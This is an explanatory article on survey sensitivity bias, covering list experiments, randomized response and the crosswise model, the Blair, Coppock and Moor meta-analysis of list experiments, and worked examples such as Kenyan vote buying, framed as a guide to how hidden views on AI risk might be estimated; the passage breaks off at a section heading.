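# How large sensitivity bias in surveys usually is, and what that implies for hidden views on AI risk

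## What sensitivity bias is and how surveys measure it

Sensitivity bias is the error that enters a survey when people answer a question untruthfully because its topic is sensitive. Some respondents deny having taken drugs, some claim to have voted when they didn't, and some praise a president they dislike. Researchers have worried about such answers since George Gallup ran the first nationwide sample survey in 1936. Anyone who claims that many people secretly fear advanced AI, or secretly think the fear is overblown, relies on a guess about how often people hide their views. Measurements of sensitivity bias on other topics are a starting point for that guess.

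Sensitivity bias is more commonly known by an older name, social desirability bias, which suggests that people lie to look good. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer the wider term because people also misreport to avoid harm, such as a fine or a visit from the police. Their study pools thirty years of experiments on the subject, and their definition is the one to start from.

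### The definition and its sign

Call the share of people who truly have a trait π*, and the share who report it when an interviewer simply asks them π. Sensitivity bias is the difference between the two:

δ = π − π*

If 30 percent of voters in a town took a bribe and 20 percent admit it when asked directly, the bias is −10 percentage points, which is underreporting. If 60 percent voted and 70 percent say they did, the bias is +10 points, which is overreporting.

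δ includes only the part of the difference that comes from the sensitivity of the question. In the 1952 American National Election Study, 74 percent of respondents reported voting, while official turnout was 63 percent. Shame about not voting may explain some of those 11 points, but some respondents may have misremembered, and non-voters may have been less willing to take part in the survey. The definition also assumes that each person has one true answer, so the idea of bias does not apply to a respondent who has never thought about a policy and makes up an opinion on the spot.

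Researchers seldom know π*. For some behaviours they can run a validation study, checking each person's answer against a record such as a voter file or a tax return, but no such record exists for opinions. So they also ask about the same trait with an indirect question, which conceals each individual's answer but still allows an estimate for the group. They treat the indirect estimate as a stand-in for the truth and calculate the gap as the direct estimate minus the indirect one. A negative gap means underreporting, just as a negative δ does. Some authors subtract the other way round, so readers need to flip the sign of those figures before comparing them.

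### The list experiment

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the list experiment, also called the item count technique, in her 1984 dissertation, and an early application was measuring drug use. The researcher writes a short list of harmless statements and splits the sample at random. People in the control group hear the list and say how many of the statements apply to them, but not which ones. People in the treatment group hear the same list with the sensitive statement added, and also give only a number. Because the split is random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both groups' averages. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

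A survey of vote buying in Kenya, which the political scientist Eric Kramon reported in 2016, is a good worked example. Interviewers spoke to a nationally representative sample of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The control list had four statements: that politicians put up posters in the respondent's area, that the respondent read a newspaper almost daily to follow the campaign, that they met a politician personally, and that they discussed the campaign with a chief or other traditional leader. One treatment group heard a fifth statement about receiving money from a party or politician, and another heard a fifth statement about having voted for a party or politician because of such money. Blair and colleagues print how many people in each group gave each number, and the last three columns below are calculated from those counts.

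| Group | Answered "1" | Answered "2" | Answered "3" | Answered "4" | Answered "5" | Respondents | Statements counted in total | Mean per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | not possible | 622 | 1,076 | 1.73 |
| "Received money" added | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 653 | 1,263 | 1.93 |
| "Voted because of money" added | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 569 | 1,118 | 1.96 |

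Subtracting the control mean from the "received money" mean gives 0.204, so the list experiment estimate of the share of Kenyans who received money is 20.4 percent. For "voted because of money", the difference before rounding is 0.235, or 23.5 percent.

The interviewers also asked both questions directly, and the supplement to *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* reports the answers. When asked directly, 23.0 percent said they had received money, 2.6 points more than the list estimate. Only 7.6 percent said they had voted because of it, 15.9 points below the list estimate. Kenyans seem to have been quite willing to tell an interviewer that a politician had given them money, but much less willing to admit that it had influenced their vote.

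Each list estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to random sampling) of about 5 points, against 1 point or less for the direct questions. Combining the two errors gives a 95 percent interval of about −26 to −6 for the "voted because of money" gap and about −7 to +12 for the "received money" gap, so only the second includes zero. The list estimate is also higher for being swayed by money than for receiving it. The true shares can't be in that order, since nobody can vote for a party because it gave them money without having received money. Kramon's chapter *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya* rounds both shares to about 20 percent, which would still mean that practically every handout bought a vote. Sampling error can easily explain why the estimate for being swayed is higher. If it does, the true share of swayed voters is probably below 23.5 percent and the underreporting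 somewhat smaller than 16 points, though still large.

A list estimate equals the true share only under two assumptions beyond random assignment. The first, which survey methodologists call "no design effects", is that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the harmless ones. The second, "no liars", is that people count the sensitive statement whenever it applies to them. Someone to whom all five statements apply can't answer truthfully without revealing that the sensitive one does. In the Kenyan control group, 25 of 622 people (4 percent) counted all four harmless statements, so about the same share of the treatment groups would have been in that position if the sensitive statement applied to them. The format also doesn't help with people who won't admit the truth to themselves.

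Interpreting the gap as sensitivity bias requires a few more assumptions. The direct question and the list must use equivalent wording and go to the same population, question order must not affect the answers, and people must skip both formats equally often. Blair and colleagues accept that readers may doubt these assumptions, but write that the gap still measures how much the two techniques differ.

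### Randomized response and the crosswise model

The idea of concealing individual answers is about two decades older than the list experiment. Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), reasoned that people would cooperate more if an honest answer revealed less about them, even to the interviewer. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of misreporting research, describes a simple modern version in which each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully whether they have ever used illegal drugs. If it lands tails, they say "yes" regardless. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people say "no". About 50 people will have flipped heads, including all 20 who said "no", so the other 30 or so said "yes" truthfully. That puts drug use at about 60 percent of the group. No single "yes" shows that a person has used drugs, because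 the coin may have produced it. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2011) gives the general formula, which subtracts the probability of an automatic "yes" from the share of "yes" answers and divides the result by the probability of getting the real question. Here that is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

Warner's device was a spinner that stopped at the letter A with a known probability p and at B otherwise. Each respondent belonged to group A or group B, spun the pointer out of the interviewer's sight, and said only whether it had stopped at the letter of their own group. If π is the true share of people in group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). Setting this equal to the observed share and solving for π gives the estimate. The choice of p determines how much privacy respondents have. At p = 1 the method is a direct question, and at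 p = 0.5 the answers carry no information about group membership. Values in between protect respondents but require a larger sample. Warner left open whether people would tell the truth under this protection, calling it primarily an empirical question.

Yu, Tian and Tang (2008) proposed the crosswise model, which needs no spinner. The respondent reads a sensitive question and a harmless one together and says only whether the two answers are the same (both "yes" or both "no") or different. The researcher must know what share of people would answer "yes" to the harmless question. That share must not be one half, and the answer must be unrelated to the sensitive trait. Birthdays work well. For example, about a quarter of people have a mother born in January, February or March. If 20 percent of a group have evaded tax, then 5 percent of the group should answer "yes" to both questions (a quarter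 of 20) and 60 percent "no" to both (three quarters of 80), so 65 percent should report "same". The researcher works backwards from the observed 65 percent to the 20 percent with Warner's algebra, using the mother's birthday in place of the spinner.

### The rule that more is better

When two survey formats give different figures, researchers usually apply a rule called "more is better". They treat the higher estimate as more accurate if the trait is embarrassing and the lower one if it is admirable. Jerke's *Handle with care* traces the rule to a 1991 article by Umesh and Peterson. Reading the Kenyan figures of 7.6 and 23.5 percent as evidence of concealment depends on this rule.

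The rule that a higher estimate is a more accurate one assumes that people who have an embarrassing trait may deny it, but nobody who lacks the trait will appear to claim it. Indirect formats can violate this assumption, because a respondent who miscounts a list or misunderstands the instructions may be counted as having the trait. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have evaded tax. Asked directly, 40 of the evaders admit it, for an estimate of 4 percent. Now suppose an indirect format persuades no more evaders to be honest, but confuses 60 of the 900 honest taxpayers into answers that count as admissions. The estimate rises to the correct 10 percent, so under the rule the format counts as a success, although it made nobody more honest. With 120 confused taxpayers the estimate would be 16 percent, which is too high, but the rule would still rank it as the most accurate of the three.

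Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a higher estimate may come from more true admissions or from more false ones, and that only individual-level records can separate the two. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested randomized response and the crosswise model this way. However often indirect formats fail in practice, interpreting a gap between direct and indirect estimates as sensitivity bias depends to some degree on assuming that the higher estimate is more accurate.

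### Pooling many studies

Because a single gap is so noisy, researchers combine many of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. Blair and colleagues use a random-effects model, which allows each study its own true bias, whereas the simplest models assume that all studies measure the same one. This allowance matters because the bias in a question about vote buying may differ between Nicaragua and Lebanon, and the bias in a question about racial prejudice may differ from both. In a random-effects model, an observed gap differs from the average both because the true bias in that setting is higher or lower and because of sampling error.

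The model mainly estimates the average of the true biases, μ, and their standard deviation around that average, τ. Blair and colleagues weight each study by 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ is the study's own standard error. More precise studies therefore count for more, but their advantage shrinks as τ grows. For example, suppose one study has a standard error of 5.2 points, as in the Kenyan "voted because of money" comparison, and another has a standard error of 2 points. If the true bias were the same everywhere, the second study would get nearly seven times the weight of the first. With a τ of 8 points, it gets only about a third more, because even a perfect measurement in one place is a poor guide to the bias in another.

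Such an analysis produces two kinds of interval. A confidence interval, or its Bayesian counterpart, the credible interval, expresses uncertainty about the average bias. A 95 percent credible interval contains the average with 95 percent probability, given the data and the model, while a 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95 percent of repeated samples. A predictive interval is the range in which the true bias of a new study should fall. Suppose a hundred very large surveys show an average bias of −5 points with a standard deviation of 8. The 95 percent interval for the average runs from roughly −6.6 to −3.4 and would narrow with more surveys. The 95 percent predictive interval runs from about −21 to +11, and more surveys would barely narrow it, because the biases themselves differ that widely.

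For a topic that nobody has yet studied with indirect questions, the predictive interval is the relevant one, but it applies only to the extent that the topic resembles those in the pooled studies.

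## The four conditions under which people misreport

How closely a new topic resembles the ones in the pooled studies depends largely on why people misreport. Blair and colleagues object that the phrase "social desirability" leaves open who desires the answer and why the respondent should care. Their alternative, which they call social reference theory, starts with that "who". They argue that a respondent's answer suffers from sensitivity bias if and only if four conditions hold at once:

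1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or organisation whose reaction matters to them as they answer. It could be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, an employer, the state, or the respondent's own conscience.
2. The respondent believes that the referent can learn the answer, either exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers no answer at all.
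4. The respondent expects that a different answer would have a cost, for themselves or for someone else. The cost may be embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence.

All but the first of these conditions are beliefs, and they can be wrong. People may lie in a confidential survey because they don't trust it, or answer honestly in one that isn't confidential because they suspect nothing. Interviewers for Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people across Africa, tell respondents that they work for an independent organisation that doesn't represent the government. At the end, they ask respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, reports that 38 percent thought it was the government in the network's sixth round of surveys.

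### Taking one condition away

When an interviewer asks a citizen of a police state whether they voted for the president, all four conditions plausibly hold. The regime is on the citizen's mind, its informants might get hold of the answers, propaganda has made clear which answer the regime wants, and any other answer could lead to harassment or prison. If the citizen becomes certain that no official will see the answer, the second condition fails and they can safely admit voting for someone else. If two factions are fighting over the succession and nobody can tell which will win, the third fails, because the citizen no longer knows which answer the regime wants.

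Tannenberg examined the second and fourth conditions using the Afrobarometer question about who respondents think sent the interviewer. In Guinea in 2013, 56 percent of the people who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted President Alpha Condé "a lot", against 31 percent of those who didn't think so. In Ghana, a much more democratic country, the gap was only 4 points. Ghanaians who thought the government had sent the interviewer had little reason to fear it, so the fourth condition was missing. Across more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries, people who suspected the government had sent the interviewer answered political questions differently from other respondents in the more autocratic countries, but not in the more democratic ones. Their answers to harmless questions, such as whether they trust their neighbours, didn't differ anywhere. The journal version,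 *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg 2022), covers more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries.

The 25-point difference in Guinea isn't a measurement of sensitivity bias, because people weren't randomly assigned to suspect the government. Condé's supporters may have been more inclined to assume that his government was behind the survey. The harmless questions don't rule this out, since his supporters needn't trust their neighbours any more than other people do. The difference could also be smaller than the true bias. Some people who believed the interviewer was independent may still have given safe answers, and the comparison treats those answers as honest.

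The fourth condition can also fail for an illegal act. Blair and colleagues mention Cesi Cruz's study of vote buying in the Philippines. Cruz suggested that people admitted to it fairly freely because the authorities there rarely enforce the law against it.

Voter turnout in a democracy involves different referents. In many places whether someone voted is a public record, so respondents have little reason to worry about the state finding out. The remaining referents are the interviewer, anyone at home within earshot, and the respondent's own conscience. Admitting to not voting risks shame at having neglected a civic duty. A web survey removes the interviewer. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment during the 2019 local elections in Norway, in which Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web questionnaire and compared their answers with official records.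 Overreporting was 4.2 percent by phone and 2.8 percent on the web, while underreporting was 0.3 percent in both.

Holbrook and Krosnick (2009), in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, found a similar pattern with list experiments. The list format produced significantly lower turnout estimates than a direct question in a national telephone survey of Americans, but not in eight national internet surveys. The theory predicts this, since a list hides the answer from an interviewer and the internet surveys had no interviewer. The comparison is weaker evidence than the Norwegian experiment because it is between separate surveys. In Norway, removing the interviewer eliminated only about a third of the overreporting, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer can't be the whole explanation. Some of the remainder may not be sensitivity bias.

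### Three motives, and what an indirect question can do about them

Bursztyn and colleagues divide the reasons for misreporting by what the respondent is trying to protect. Material costs are tangible losses, such as prosecution, a lost job or the end of a welfare payment. Social-image concerns are about what other people will think of the respondent, and self-image concerns are about what respondents will think of themselves. Self-image concerns can lead people to misreport even when they are certain that nobody else will see their answers. All three are versions of the fourth condition. When respondents are their own referent, the first two conditions hold automatically, because people always know their own answers.

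People may fear material harm from their answers even when promised anonymity, and that fear is sometimes reasonable. Bursztyn and colleagues cite work by Lease and others showing that the seemingly anonymous worker numbers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers recruit survey takers, could reveal workers' identities. They also cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a five-digit postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87 percent of the US population. Researchers routinely collect such details and often publish their data.

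Both material costs and damage to one's social image depend on somebody else learning the answer. A list experiment, randomised response or the crosswise model can therefore ease both worries, as long as respondents understand the method and trust it. Even the researchers can't work out later what an individual answered, except when a respondent counts every statement on a list or none. Simpler measures include a secret ballot during the interview, a screen between respondent and interviewer, and questions played through headphones. Blair and colleagues point out that these protect against interviewers and bystanders, but that researchers or the state can often link the answers to names afterwards. In a study of riots, Alexandra Scacco linked answers about taking part to individuals only through a random code that she could match up at her home university.

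None of these methods can detect misreporting that protects a person's self-image. Suppose a man drinks heavily but has persuaded himself that he drinks about as much as everyone else. If a list includes "I drink too much", he doesn't count it. He gives the same false answer to a direct question, so the gap between the two formats is zero even though both estimates are wrong. A small gap is therefore evidence that people aren't hiding much from others, but it reveals very little about whether they are deceiving themselves.

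When people misreport to protect their self-image, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest asking about other people's behaviour, wording the question so that it excuses the embarrassing answer, or paying for accurate answers where they can be checked. The evidence on forgiving wording is mixed. In one experiment that Holbrook and Krosnick review, Abelson, Loftus and Greenwald asked people whether they had voted in the 1988 primaries, after telling some of them that most people aren't able to vote in every election. This did not significantly change reported turnout.

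### Errors that are not sensitivity bias

Turnout surveys also show how large errors unrelated to sensitivity can be. After the 1964 US presidential election, 78 percent of respondents to the American National Election Study said they had voted, while the official figure was 63 percent. Holbrook and Krosnick describe how Clausen compared this with a Census Bureau survey done at the same time, which overestimated turnout by only 5.5 points. The election study had failed to interview 25 percent of its sample at one stage or another, probably including a disproportionate number of non-voters, while the Census Bureau missed only 4 percent. The election study also interviewed people before the election, which can make them more likely to vote, and left out residents of boarding houses. The Census Bureau interviewed people only after the election and included those residents. So close to two thirds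 of the apparent overreporting seems to have come from who took part and how the survey was run, and shame could explain at most the remaining 5.5 points in that comparison.

Even those 5.5 points include honest mistakes. Among people who missed the latest election, those who usually vote are more likely to claim they voted than those who rarely vote. The usual voters may be remembering an earlier election, or their intention to vote. Belli and colleagues reduced overreporting with a question that warned people about such confusions and offered answers like "I usually vote, but didn't this time". The question both helped people remember and made it less embarrassing to admit not voting, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

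Misremembering and nonresponse should have little effect on the gap between direct and indirect estimates. Someone who misremembers voting will usually do so in both formats, and people who never take the survey are missing from both. These errors have a larger effect on a simple comparison with official totals.

Refusal to answer is harder to separate from sensitivity bias. Some topics are so private that people object to the question itself, whatever their answer. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people have taken drugs, that 100 of those users refuse to answer, and that everyone else tells the truth. The survey then finds 200 users among 900 answers, or 22 percent instead of 30, although nobody lied. Blair and colleagues define π as the share among those who answer, and they treat refusals as a possible form of sensitivity bias when the topic causes them. If those 100 users do answer a list experiment,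 its estimate will be 8 points higher than the direct question's, and the difference will look like false denials. People who skip the question because they are in a hurry don't bias the estimate if they are as likely to have taken drugs as everyone else.

People who make up an opinion on the spot have nothing to hide, but they may answer a direct question and a list experiment differently. The gap would look like concealment even though they have no hidden view. A survey on a new subject, such as the danger from advanced AI, is likely to include many such people. Blair and colleagues also leave out implicit attitudes, the unconscious associations that psychologists try to measure with reaction times, because people may be unable to report them even if they want to.

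### When people err in opposite directions

In the examples so far, everyone who misreports does so in the same direction, as almost all the studies that Blair and colleagues reviewed also assumed. But the preferred answer can depend on the respondent's social circle. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, use the example of belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Democrats who believe this and Republicans who don't may be equally reluctant to say so. One person can also face both pressures. An AI researcher might have colleagues who think talk of catastrophe is foolish and friends who think it irresponsible to keep quiet about it.

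Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, and half of those in the city and half of those in the countryside favour allowing foxhunting. In the city, where hunting is unpopular, 60 of the 300 supporters claim to oppose it. In the countryside, where opposing it is unpopular, 60 of the 200 opponents claim to support it.

| | Adults | Truly in favour | In favour when asked directly | Gap if the indirect estimate is exactly right |
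|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 600 | 300 (50%) | 240 (40%) | −10 points |
| Countryside | 400 | 200 (50%) | 260 (65%) | +15 points |
| Whole district | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 0 points |

In this district 120 people, or 12 percent, gave a false answer, but the overall gap, and so the sensitivity bias, is zero. A pollster who only wants the district's total can safely ask directly. But it would be wrong to conclude that people in the district answer honestly about hunting, or that the direct answers are accurate for the city or the countryside. The "more is better" rule also fails, because in the countryside the lower figure is the true one.

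Hatz and Randahl simulated this situation with computer-generated surveys of 2,000 respondents, half of whom received the list with the sensitive item. They divided respondents into two groups and set the true share with the trait at 25 percent in each. In group A people hid the trait, and in group B people who lacked it feigned it. They then increased group B from none of the sample to half of it, running each version 1,000 times. The estimated sensitivity bias shrank quickly towards zero, even while group B was fairly small. It also shrank, though less, when group B didn't find the topic sensitive. The quick drop with feigning is partly due to the set-up, in which three quarters of group B lacked the trait and so had a reason to misreport, compared with the one quarter of group A who had it. Hatz and Randahl acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

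In the list experiment, subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's still gave the correct 25 percent in every version. More elaborate methods that combine the direct answers with the list answers generally overestimated the trait, because they assume that nobody falsely claims it when asked directly. A common diagnostic test relies on the same assumption, along with the usual ones about lists. Once group B made up about a quarter of the sample, the test consistently signalled a problem, although every simulated respondent had counted the list honestly. Hatz and Randahl worry that researchers who see such a warning, or an unexpected gap near zero, will conclude that their experiment failed and not publish it. The published record would then contain too few cases of opposite pressures.

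It is unclear how common such cases are in real surveys. Several list experiments have found apparent differences in bias between groups defined by party, education or gender, but Hatz and Randahl concede that none is large enough to establish that the groups err in opposite directions. Splitting the sample also makes already noisy list estimates noisier. Hatz and Randahl advise researchers to work out in advance which groups might feel opposite pressures, and to test those groups separately.

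## Average bias by topic in thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment run up to 31 December 2017, published or not. They searched Google Scholar, the preprint server SSRN, the data archive Dataverse and seven years of political science conference programmes, and they followed citations of Miller's dissertation and other early papers. They assumed they would miss some, because colleagues had told them about experiments that nobody wrote up and whose data were lost.

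The search produced 487 experiments in 154 papers. Blair and colleagues could obtain both list and direct estimates for 285 of them. They then dropped the experiments on topics that the original researchers didn't consider sensitive, which left 264 experiments in 92 papers. One survey can contribute several experiments, because each sensitive statement counts separately.

### From a survey to a gap

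Where the original data were available, Blair and colleagues recalculated the list estimate. Otherwise they worked from printed tables of counts, like the Kenyan one above, or took the published estimate and its standard error. If a paper gave no standard error, they filled one in with a statistical model. They describe this as rare, but their supplement suggests that it wasn't. It lists the same standard error, 8.8 points, for all six questions in a survey of 160 auctioneers, and almost identical figures for papers with samples of similar size. A model based largely on sample size would produce such uniformity, so the weights of those studies in the averages are educated guesses.

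The direct estimates all come from the original papers. Blair and colleagues chose not to look up figures in public opinion surveys, so that nobody could accuse them of picking numbers that favoured or hurt the list experiment. They calculated the standard error of each gap as

SE(gap) = √(SE(list)² + SE(direct)²)

For the Kenyan "voted because of money" question, the list estimate has a standard error of 5.2 points and the direct estimate 0.6, so the gap between them has a standard error of √(5.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 5.2 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the list estimate. The formula assumes the two estimates are independent, which isn't quite right when the same people answer both questions. If the estimates are positively correlated, as Blair and colleagues assume, the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty.

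Blair and colleagues then grouped the experiments by topic and by the direction in which the original researchers expected people to misreport. In a few cases they had to make the prediction themselves. The predicted direction determines which average a gap enters, but not how the gap is calculated. Because each experiment is sorted by a single direction, a survey in which people face pressure in opposite directions, like the ones Hatz and Randahl simulated, would count as having little bias.

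For each group with at least three experiments, Blair and colleagues fitted the random-effects model described earlier, which treats the true biases as draws from a normal distribution. They used flat priors, which build in no expectation about the size of the bias. Prejudice based on gender and prejudice based on class each had fewer than three experiments, so they have no averages.

### When a gap counts as a bias

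Blair and colleagues interpret these gaps as sensitivity bias, which requires the assumptions described earlier about wording, question order, skipped questions and population. How easily a study meets them depends on who gets the direct question. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues describe the common designs in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013). Some researchers split the sample into three groups, where two get different versions of the list and the third gets the direct question. Others ask the direct question only of the control group, or of everyone.

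When respondents are split at random into three groups, nobody answers both the list and the direct question, so question order can't distort the comparison. If everybody answers both, the population is the same, but people who have just seen a sensitive statement in a list may guess what the researcher is after and answer the direct question more carefully. Three of the experiments in the meta-analysis don't reliably avoid order effects or population differences, because their direct estimates come from other researchers' surveys.

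Blair and colleagues could also test the "no design effects" assumption in 166 experiments, and 160 passed. The test detects patterns of answers that couldn't occur if people counted the harmless statements in the same way on both lists. It can miss smaller distortions, and researchers may not have published lists that failed badly.

Some gaps between direct and list estimates in the collection are hard to interpret as bias. In one experiment by Chad Kiewiet de Jonge and David Nickerson, 96 percent of 600 respondents said when asked directly that they had been aware an election was taking place, while the list estimate was 37 percent. It is much more likely that the list undercounted than that 59 percent of the sample falsely claimed to have known about the election.

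### The averages

The table lists all the averages that Blair and colleagues report, in percentage points. Each 50 percent predictive interval should contain the true bias in half of new studies on that topic.

| Topic | Predicted error | Experiments | Average gap | 95% credible interval | 50% predictive interval | 95% predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Underreporting | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 | −14 to −3 | −25 to +8 |
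| Voter turnout | Overreporting | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 | 0 to +13 | −12 to +26 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 | +1 to +7 | −5 to +12 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 | −5 to +2 | −12 to +9 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 | −8 to +6 | −22 to +20 |
| Attitudes about sexual orientation | Overreporting | 5 | −2 | −19 to +14 | −12 to +8 | −31 to +27 |
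| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 | −16 to 0 | −31 to +16 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 | +5 to +24 | −14 to +42 |
| All experiments | Underreporting | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 | −11 to +4 | −26 to +19 |
| All experiments | Overreporting | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 | +3 to +20 | −13 to +36 |

Some numbers in the text of the original article differ from those in this table. A note on Coppock's website, *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, corrects ten numbers in the text and one sentence that relied on a wrong number. The table was right in every case, and the conclusions are unchanged. The most misleading error had the wrong sign: the text gives the underreporting average for attitudes to gay people as +2, when it is −1.0. The text also gives the 95 percent predictive interval for racial prejudice as −16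 to +16, when it is −5.2 to +12.8. Other corrections are smaller, such as changing the average for all underreporting studies from −3 to −3.5.

Vote buying is the clearest case of underreporting, with an average of −8.4 percentage points before rounding. That figure may be slightly too large because the supplement lists two experiments twice, and both are among those with the largest gaps in the group. A 2008 experiment in Nicaragua appears under the paper that first reported it and again under a later paper by Kiewiet de Jonge, with the same question, the same 995 respondents and the same estimates of 2.4 percent (direct) and 24.3 percent (list). A Honduran experiment with 993 respondents also appears twice. Counting each experiment once, with roughly the same weighting, gives an average of about −7, which still indicates that people underreport vote buying.

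The turnout average of +7 is harder to interpret because its credible interval includes zero. Blair and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explains at most a small part of the overreporting that researchers find when they check survey answers against official records. Their estimate doesn't fit this very well, because they put overreporting in early American election surveys at 10 to 15 points, and 7 points would be about half of that or more. But two of the three largest gaps, +21 and +16, come from one study of a Russian presidential election. The other eight experiments have a simple average of about +3, which would fit their conclusion better.

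People in authoritarian countries overreport support for the regime by 14.2 percentage points on average and underreport opposition by 8. The experiments on support all took place in Russia (14) or China (7), so the average describes those two governments at the times studied better than authoritarian rule in general.

### Why the headline is "smaller than 10 points"

The article's abstract describes sensitivity biases as "typically smaller than 10 percentage points", yet the average for overreporting is +12. Both are correct because about three quarters of the experiments (196 of 264) concern traits that people are expected to underreport, for which the average is only −3.5. Weighting the two averages by the number of experiments gives a bias of about 6 points in the predicted direction. Of the eight topic averages, only the one for regime support exceeds 10 points.

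This headline is easy to misremember as an average. *A Scent of Strategy* (Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, 2024) cites the meta-analysis for the claim that list experiments improve on direct questions by 10 points on average. No average in the meta-analysis supports that, since its two overall figures are −3.5 and +12.

Regime support accounts for 21 of the 68 overreporting experiments (31 percent), a large share that doesn't explain the +12 by itself. The supplement lists 66 of the 68 experiments individually, and the next table shows the simple average gap for each group. These averages ignore differences in precision, so they won't exactly match the model's, but the average for all 66 is +11, close to the model's +12.

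| Overreporting experiments | Number | Simple average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14 |
| Motivation for public service | 12 | +21 |
| Voter turnout | 10 | +6 |
| Attitudes to gay people | 5 | −1 |
| Everything else | 18 | +9 |

The largest average bias comes from a single paper by Seung Hyun Kim and Sangmook Kim on public service motivation. They tested three statements four times each: that the respondent is willing to risk personal loss to help society, that they like their job better than the average worker does, and that meaningful public service is very important to them. Direct agreement exceeded the list estimate by 7 to 39 percentage points. In one sample of 1,200 people, 72 percent agreed directly that public service was very important to them, while the list estimate was 33 percent.

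The 45 experiments that aren't about regime support still average about +10. Leaving out the Kims' twelve as well lowers the average to about +6, and that figure also depends on a few odd cases, including the experiment on awareness of an election. So nearly half of the evidence for large overreporting comes from one kind of political question in two countries and from one paper about devotion to public service. The gaps are usually smaller for other questions where people might want to look good. For example, four experiments on blood donation by Takahiro Tsuchiya and colleagues found gaps between +1 and +13.

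Part of the difference between underreporting and overreporting may be arithmetic. If 5 percent of people have a trait, underreporting can't exceed 5 points, and some of the behaviours in the underreporting group are that rare. In Miller's original experiment, 1.1 percent of people admitted to having tried heroin when asked directly, while the list estimate was 1.4 percent with a standard error of almost 4 points. With so few heroin users, the gap will be close to zero whether or not they tell the truth.

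### Topics outside the main four

The table of averages covers four political science literatures, which together contain 105 experiments. The other 159 experiments, 60 percent of the total, cover subjects such as shoplifting and breastfeeding. Blair and colleagues didn't estimate separate averages for these subjects, but the supplement gives the results for each experiment.

The largest apparent underreporting often occurs where an honest answer could end someone's career. In a survey of American college athletes by James Druckman and colleagues, 5.7 percent said when asked directly that they had knowingly taken a performance-enhancing drug banned by the body that runs college sport. The list estimate was 39.4 percent. For having more than five alcoholic drinks in a typical week, the direct figure was 49.5 percent and the list figure 46.9 percent. An athlete risks a ban by admitting to doping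 but risks very little by admitting to drinking. Dan Dalton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked auctioneers about six kinds of professional misconduct, such as inventing bids. The list estimates were between 8 and 34 percentage points higher than the direct ones.

People can also underreport things they wouldn't be punished for. In Sri Lanka, 1.4 percent of 1,800 people told Richard Traunmüller and colleagues directly that they had been sexually assaulted, but the list estimate was 13.4 percent. Victims had broken no rule, but the topic carries stigma and an interviewer was asking. The threat of punishment also doesn't always produce a gap. When Amy Hinsley and colleagues asked orchid growers and traders about four ways of breaking the rules on trading wild plants, the direct estimates were slightly higher than the list estimates for all four. They may have had nothing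 to fear, or the list may not have reassured them.

Many gaps are small for opinions in democracies. During the 2016 presidential campaign, commentators wondered whether "shy" Trump supporters were misleading pollsters. Coppock's experiment with 5,290 Americans found 32.5 percent support for Trump when he asked directly and 29.6 percent with the list. Shy supporters would have made the list estimate higher. Margaret Lippitt and colleagues asked about five critical attitudes to breastfeeding in public, and all five gaps were between −5 and +5 percentage points.

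The −3.5 average for underreporting also includes some studies in which direct questions gave much higher estimates than lists, the opposite of what underreporting would produce. Allison Ahart and Paul Sackett asked people whether they had ever done slow, sloppy work on purpose. When asked directly, 51 percent said yes, but two list experiments produced estimates of 10 and 35 percent. Alyssa Arentoft and colleagues asked HIV patients about seven risky or dishonest behaviours, including missing their medication, and the direct estimate was higher for six of them. People have little reason to falsely admit to such behaviour, so these lists probably undercounted it, through chance or because respondents found the task difficult. If so, they pull the average towards zero. The average can therefore combine sincere answers on some topics with failed lists on others.

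The data also contain a few errors. In a study of American atheism, the direct estimate is 19 percent for both "I believe in god" and "I do not believe in god." One of these must be wrong, but the mistake hardly affects the overall average because the list estimate for "I believe in god" has such a large standard error (15.5 points).

### The missing bias in questions about prejudice

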